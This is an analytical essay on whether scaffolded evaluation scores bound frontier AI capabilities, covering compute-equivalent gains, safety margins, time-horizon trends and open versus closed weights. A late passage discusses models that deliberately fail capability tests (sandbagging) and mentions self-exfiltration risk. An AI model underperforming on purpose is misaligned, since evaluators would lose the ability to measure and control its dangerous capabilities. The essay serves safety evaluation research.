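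Astra's tests produced a high result, though, and high results are easier to act on, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can, whatever the scaffold. Decisions are harder for models that stay just below a threshold, since a better scaffold or a later version might lift them over it. The two versions of Mythos Preview are an example. AISI points out that its estimate of the best models' abilities rose noticeably without the release of a new model. An evaluator who had tested only the first version would still have recorded that the model could not complete *Cooling Tower*. But that version got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial controls, so its failure was almost no evidence of how it would have handled them.

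## Whether a scaffolded score is an upper bound

Suppose an evaluator runs a model in the best available scaffold, and it still scores below the level that would count as dangerous. The evaluator might treat this score as an upper bound, meaning that nobody will see a higher one. But the score could be meant as a bound on any of four things:

1. what the same model can do with other scaffolds or larger budgets
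2. what the model can do without a scaffold after training on the scaffold's outputs
3. what that trained model can do with a scaffold again
4. what the next model can do without a scaffold

The evidence is different for each.

### Other scaffolds and larger budgets

The model in the running example solves 20% of a set of tasks alone and 59% with four attempts and a perfect checker. With sixteen attempts, it would solve 97%, so 59% is an upper bound only if the number of attempts is limited to four.

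Real scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) attributes such differences to extra tools, more inference compute, and design choices based on knowledge of the test, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and writing test cases.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many such additions on one scale, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the addition. If a model trained with compute C matches, with a scaffold, a bare model trained with compute C′, the scaffold's gain is C′/C. These are some of their estimates:

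| Addition | What it beat | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers to school mathematics problems | A model with 29 times as many weights | over 26 | 200 times |
| LATS, a tree-search scaffold, on programming problems | GPT-4 without it, using GPT-3.5 | over 10 | about 80 times |
| AlphaCode's training and selection methods | A model with about four times as many weights | about 6 | under 2 times |

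Most of the additions studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. When an addition needed fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The individual estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' published results. They put the gain from LATS on a different test at about 400, but only two data points support that figure. Researchers also tend to publish tests on which their own methods do well. The measure is meaningless for tasks that no bare model of any size could do, such as those that require running code. Gains from several additions probably don't multiply, since each leaves less for the next to improve.

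Sometimes neither a fuller scaffold nor a larger budget changes the score much, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.5. A plateau like this is good evidence that the score is near the limit for the scaffolds and budgets the evaluator tried, but weaker evidence about scaffolds nobody has built yet.

Average scores can also hide what a model achieves on its best run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends looking for upper limits with a few long runs in which a person can step in. If a CAPTCHA stops an agent, an automated test records a failure, but a human attacker would solve it and let the agent continue.

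### The trained model without its scaffold

Training in the example raised the bare model's score from 20% to 50%, still below the scaffolded score of 59%. Many experiments had similar results. AgentArk's student models did slightly worse than the debates they learned from, and chess networks still play hundreds of rating points worse without search than with it. A model that only imitates its own scaffolded output is unlikely to surpass it in one round of training.

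But models have outscored their scaffolded versions when training added something else, such as correct answers or a stronger reviewer. One example is the model that Zhao and colleagues trained to name chemical reactions. Repeating the training can also raise the bare model above the original scaffolded score. If a second round in the example kept the same 77% of the scaffold's new gain, the bare model would reach 84%. The original scaffolded score is therefore a reasonable upper bound after one round of pure imitation, but not after training in general.

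### The trained model with a scaffold again

The trained model in the example fails half of its attempts. It fails four in a row with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so with the same scaffold it succeeds about 94% of the time. The original model would need twelve or thirteen attempts to match that.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, all tasks are equally hard for the model, and the checker never makes a mistake. The original model's 59% fits these assumptions, but training can change how the model's successes are distributed. The trained model's 50% could be an average of tasks it solves almost every time and tasks it almost never solves. Its attempts may also have become so similar that the second, third and fourth usually repeat the first.

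| What is true of the trained model, which averages 50% alone | Score with four attempts |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 94% |
| The checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones | 85% |
| On half of the tasks, all four attempts repeat the first | 72% |
| It has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and 10% on the others | 67% |
| It always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others | 50% |

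The flawed checker would also have lowered the original model's score with four attempts, from 59% to 49%. In the last row, the scaffold no longer helps after training, and the trained model scores lower with four attempts than the original did.

Experiments have found that training can raise a model's scaffolded score a lot or lower it slightly. Training greatly improved what the smaller Nemotron model could achieve with 200 graded attempts at informatics olympiad problems. But the model that Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics solved slightly fewer MATH-500 problems within eight tries than it had before training. An evaluator can't use the original scaffolded score or the trained model's bare score to predict which will happen, and so has to test the trained model in the scaffold.

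### The next model without a scaffold

A scaffolded score has been an upper bound on the next bare model's score in some areas but not in others. On programming contests, o3 easily beat its scaffolded predecessor. On SWE-bench, AISI found that new bare models had historically scored below the previous generation's best agent.

If the next model uses ten times as much training compute and nothing else changes, it should outperform the current model with a scaffold whose compute-equivalent gain is five, but not with one whose gain is twenty. In practice, developers also improve their data and training methods, which makes the bound less reliable. People will also run the next model with a scaffold if that improves it. The evaluator's score doesn't bound the performance of that combination, because the model is stronger and the scaffold may be too.

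### The case for a working bound

A scaffolded score by itself is not a reliable bound on any of the four, but it can support the narrower claim that the people with access to a model are unlikely to get a dangerous result from it before the next test. An evaluator making this claim needs to know only what those people could achieve with the model in that time, not everything the model could ever do.

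*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a scaffolded score is an upper bound on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The evaluators improve the prompts, fine-tuning and scaffold over several rounds, using a separate set of practice tasks. They stop when they see no more failures with trivial causes and further work brings little improvement. They also watch public leaderboards for new techniques. How much work they need to do depends on the attacker, since a government can put far more effort into a model than an amateur can.

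If the developer keeps the weights private, evaluators can fine-tune the model and use a version that doesn't refuse, while outsiders can only send it requests. The developer can also monitor those requests, revise the safety case when a better technique appears, and withdraw the model in an emergency. Limiting the claim to a set period means that nobody has to predict scaffolds years ahead, and a safety margin allows for improvements within that period.

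Developers can build in a margin by setting a low capability threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Under that rule, a model could reach the threshold while failing 95% of its attempts.

Evaluators disagree about how much elicitation is enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It considers more effort than that probably too conservative, but notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is right.

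### The case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A success proves that the model can do a task, but nobody has a principled way to tell whether a model that failed would have succeeded with a better scaffold or more training. A model that can do parts of a dangerous task might also learn the rest from material in its prompt.

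Their main example, Naptime, shows that a weak test can greatly understate what a model can do, but it doesn't show how much ability remains hidden after months of serious elicitation.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities and the weights stay secure. They don't think current evaluations meet these conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one such shortfall in a developer's framework, which listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools as ways to avoid underestimating its models but didn't show that these would match the efforts of likely attackers.

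Their objection is stronger when the danger comes from the model itself. An autonomous model could use abilities that no human evaluator or attacker had found, and it could deliberately fail a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that if a model can detect every difference its evaluator can, it can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Testing behaviour alone then gives an upper bound only if the model does not deliberately underperform.

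Fine-tuning a model on successful examples may force it to show a hidden ability, but only if the examples suit the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. The model might also need more examples than the evaluator has.

Even with an honest model and a good scaffold, a limited number of failed attempts proves little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how far a result can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed on 1% of attempts and a harmless one never would. The dangerous model would still fail all of a hundred independent attempts 37% of the time, so a hundred failures raise the odds that the model is harmless by a factor of only 2.7. Three hundred failures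 raise them by a factor of about twenty. Attempts that all use the same scaffold may share its weaknesses, in which case their failures are weaker evidence.

Davidson and colleagues also conclude that developers should treat scores as lower bounds. They recommend testing with the best available additions and taking protective measures before the model reaches the level considered dangerous. They add that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor how people use the model and can stop risky uses.

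For these reasons, a score can't be treated as a permanent limit on a model's abilities. It can still serve as a working bound on misuse, but only if the developer has evidence that its evaluators can get more out of the model than likely attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative red lines for similar reasons, and they warn against making evaluations the main basis for safety decisions.

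### Sizing the margin

Developers have expressed safety margins in training compute or in months of progress. In terms of compute, most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues studied would each use up a fivefold margin. To convert a scaffold's effect into months, an evaluator can use the time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a scaffold multiplies the time horizon by *g*, it is worth

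3.6 × log₂(*g*) months of progress

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a scaffold that doubles the time horizon equals 3.6 months of progress, a fourfold gain equals 7.2 months, and a tenfold gain equals about a year.

Suppose a developer decides that a time horizon of 80 hours would be dangerous, and its model reaches 10 hours in a strong scaffold, which is three doublings short. The developer might reserve one doubling for better scaffolds and another for the effect of training on scaffolded outputs. The third covers 3.6 months of ordinary progress, so the developer shouldn't rely on this result for versions of the model released after that.

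For a fixed model, "3.6 months" only describes the size of a gain, because METR's trend mostly reflects new models and a fixed model's weights don't improve with time. How long the model's scaffolded score remains an upper bound should depend on how quickly people find better ways to use it.

That rate is hard to predict. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests extrapolating from past improvements in elicitation when evaluators can't get close to a model's limit. In *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel began work on such forecasts for risk assessments, but acknowledged that their first attempt involved a lot of guesswork.

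The conversion is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the 3.6-month figure between about 3.2 and 4.0 months. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months, which would be enough to cancel the developer's last doubling in the example.

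The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in capability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A scaffold that doubled an old model's time horizon from 5 to 10 minutes may have added very little, so evaluators should measure a scaffold's effect on tasks about as long as those that concern them.

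METR has published a bound that holds only for a limited time. In November 2025, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Using an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, and assuming that trends would hold, it concluded that further development would pose little risk of automated AI research or of models copying themselves beyond human control. At the November 2026 rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months, so anyone who tests new models only twice a year needs at least that much margin for ordinary progress alone.

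### Closed and open weights

Keeping a model's weights private makes all of this easier. The developer can limit each user's budget, decide whether outsiders may fine-tune the model, and test it again when someone publishes a better scaffold. If the new result is too high, the developer can restrict access. A closed model that customers can fine-tune needs a wider margin, because they may be able to train a scaffold's gains into it.

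Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can train the model on its own scaffolded outputs and then put it back into a scaffold. The training can be cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. At that price, fine-tuning with 1% as much compute would cost $500,000, and some of the methods they surveyed needed less than 0.01%, or under $5,000. Evaluators also no longer have better access to the model than attackers do.

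The developer also can't set a useful expiry date for an open model because, as Goemans and colleagues note, it can't take the copies offline if it revises its assessment. The original margin has to cover every scaffold and training method that people develop while the model is still worth using. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, consider GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think even this model is hard to clear completely because later scaffolds might make a model dangerous. They conclude that arguments from inability need a large margin. For an open model near the frontier, a margin of a few months would be far too small.

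Anyone who steals a closed model's weights has the same access to it as to an open model. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined governments could steal the weights of frontier models. After such a theft, a working bound that relied on the weights being private no longer applies to the thief, even before its expiry date.
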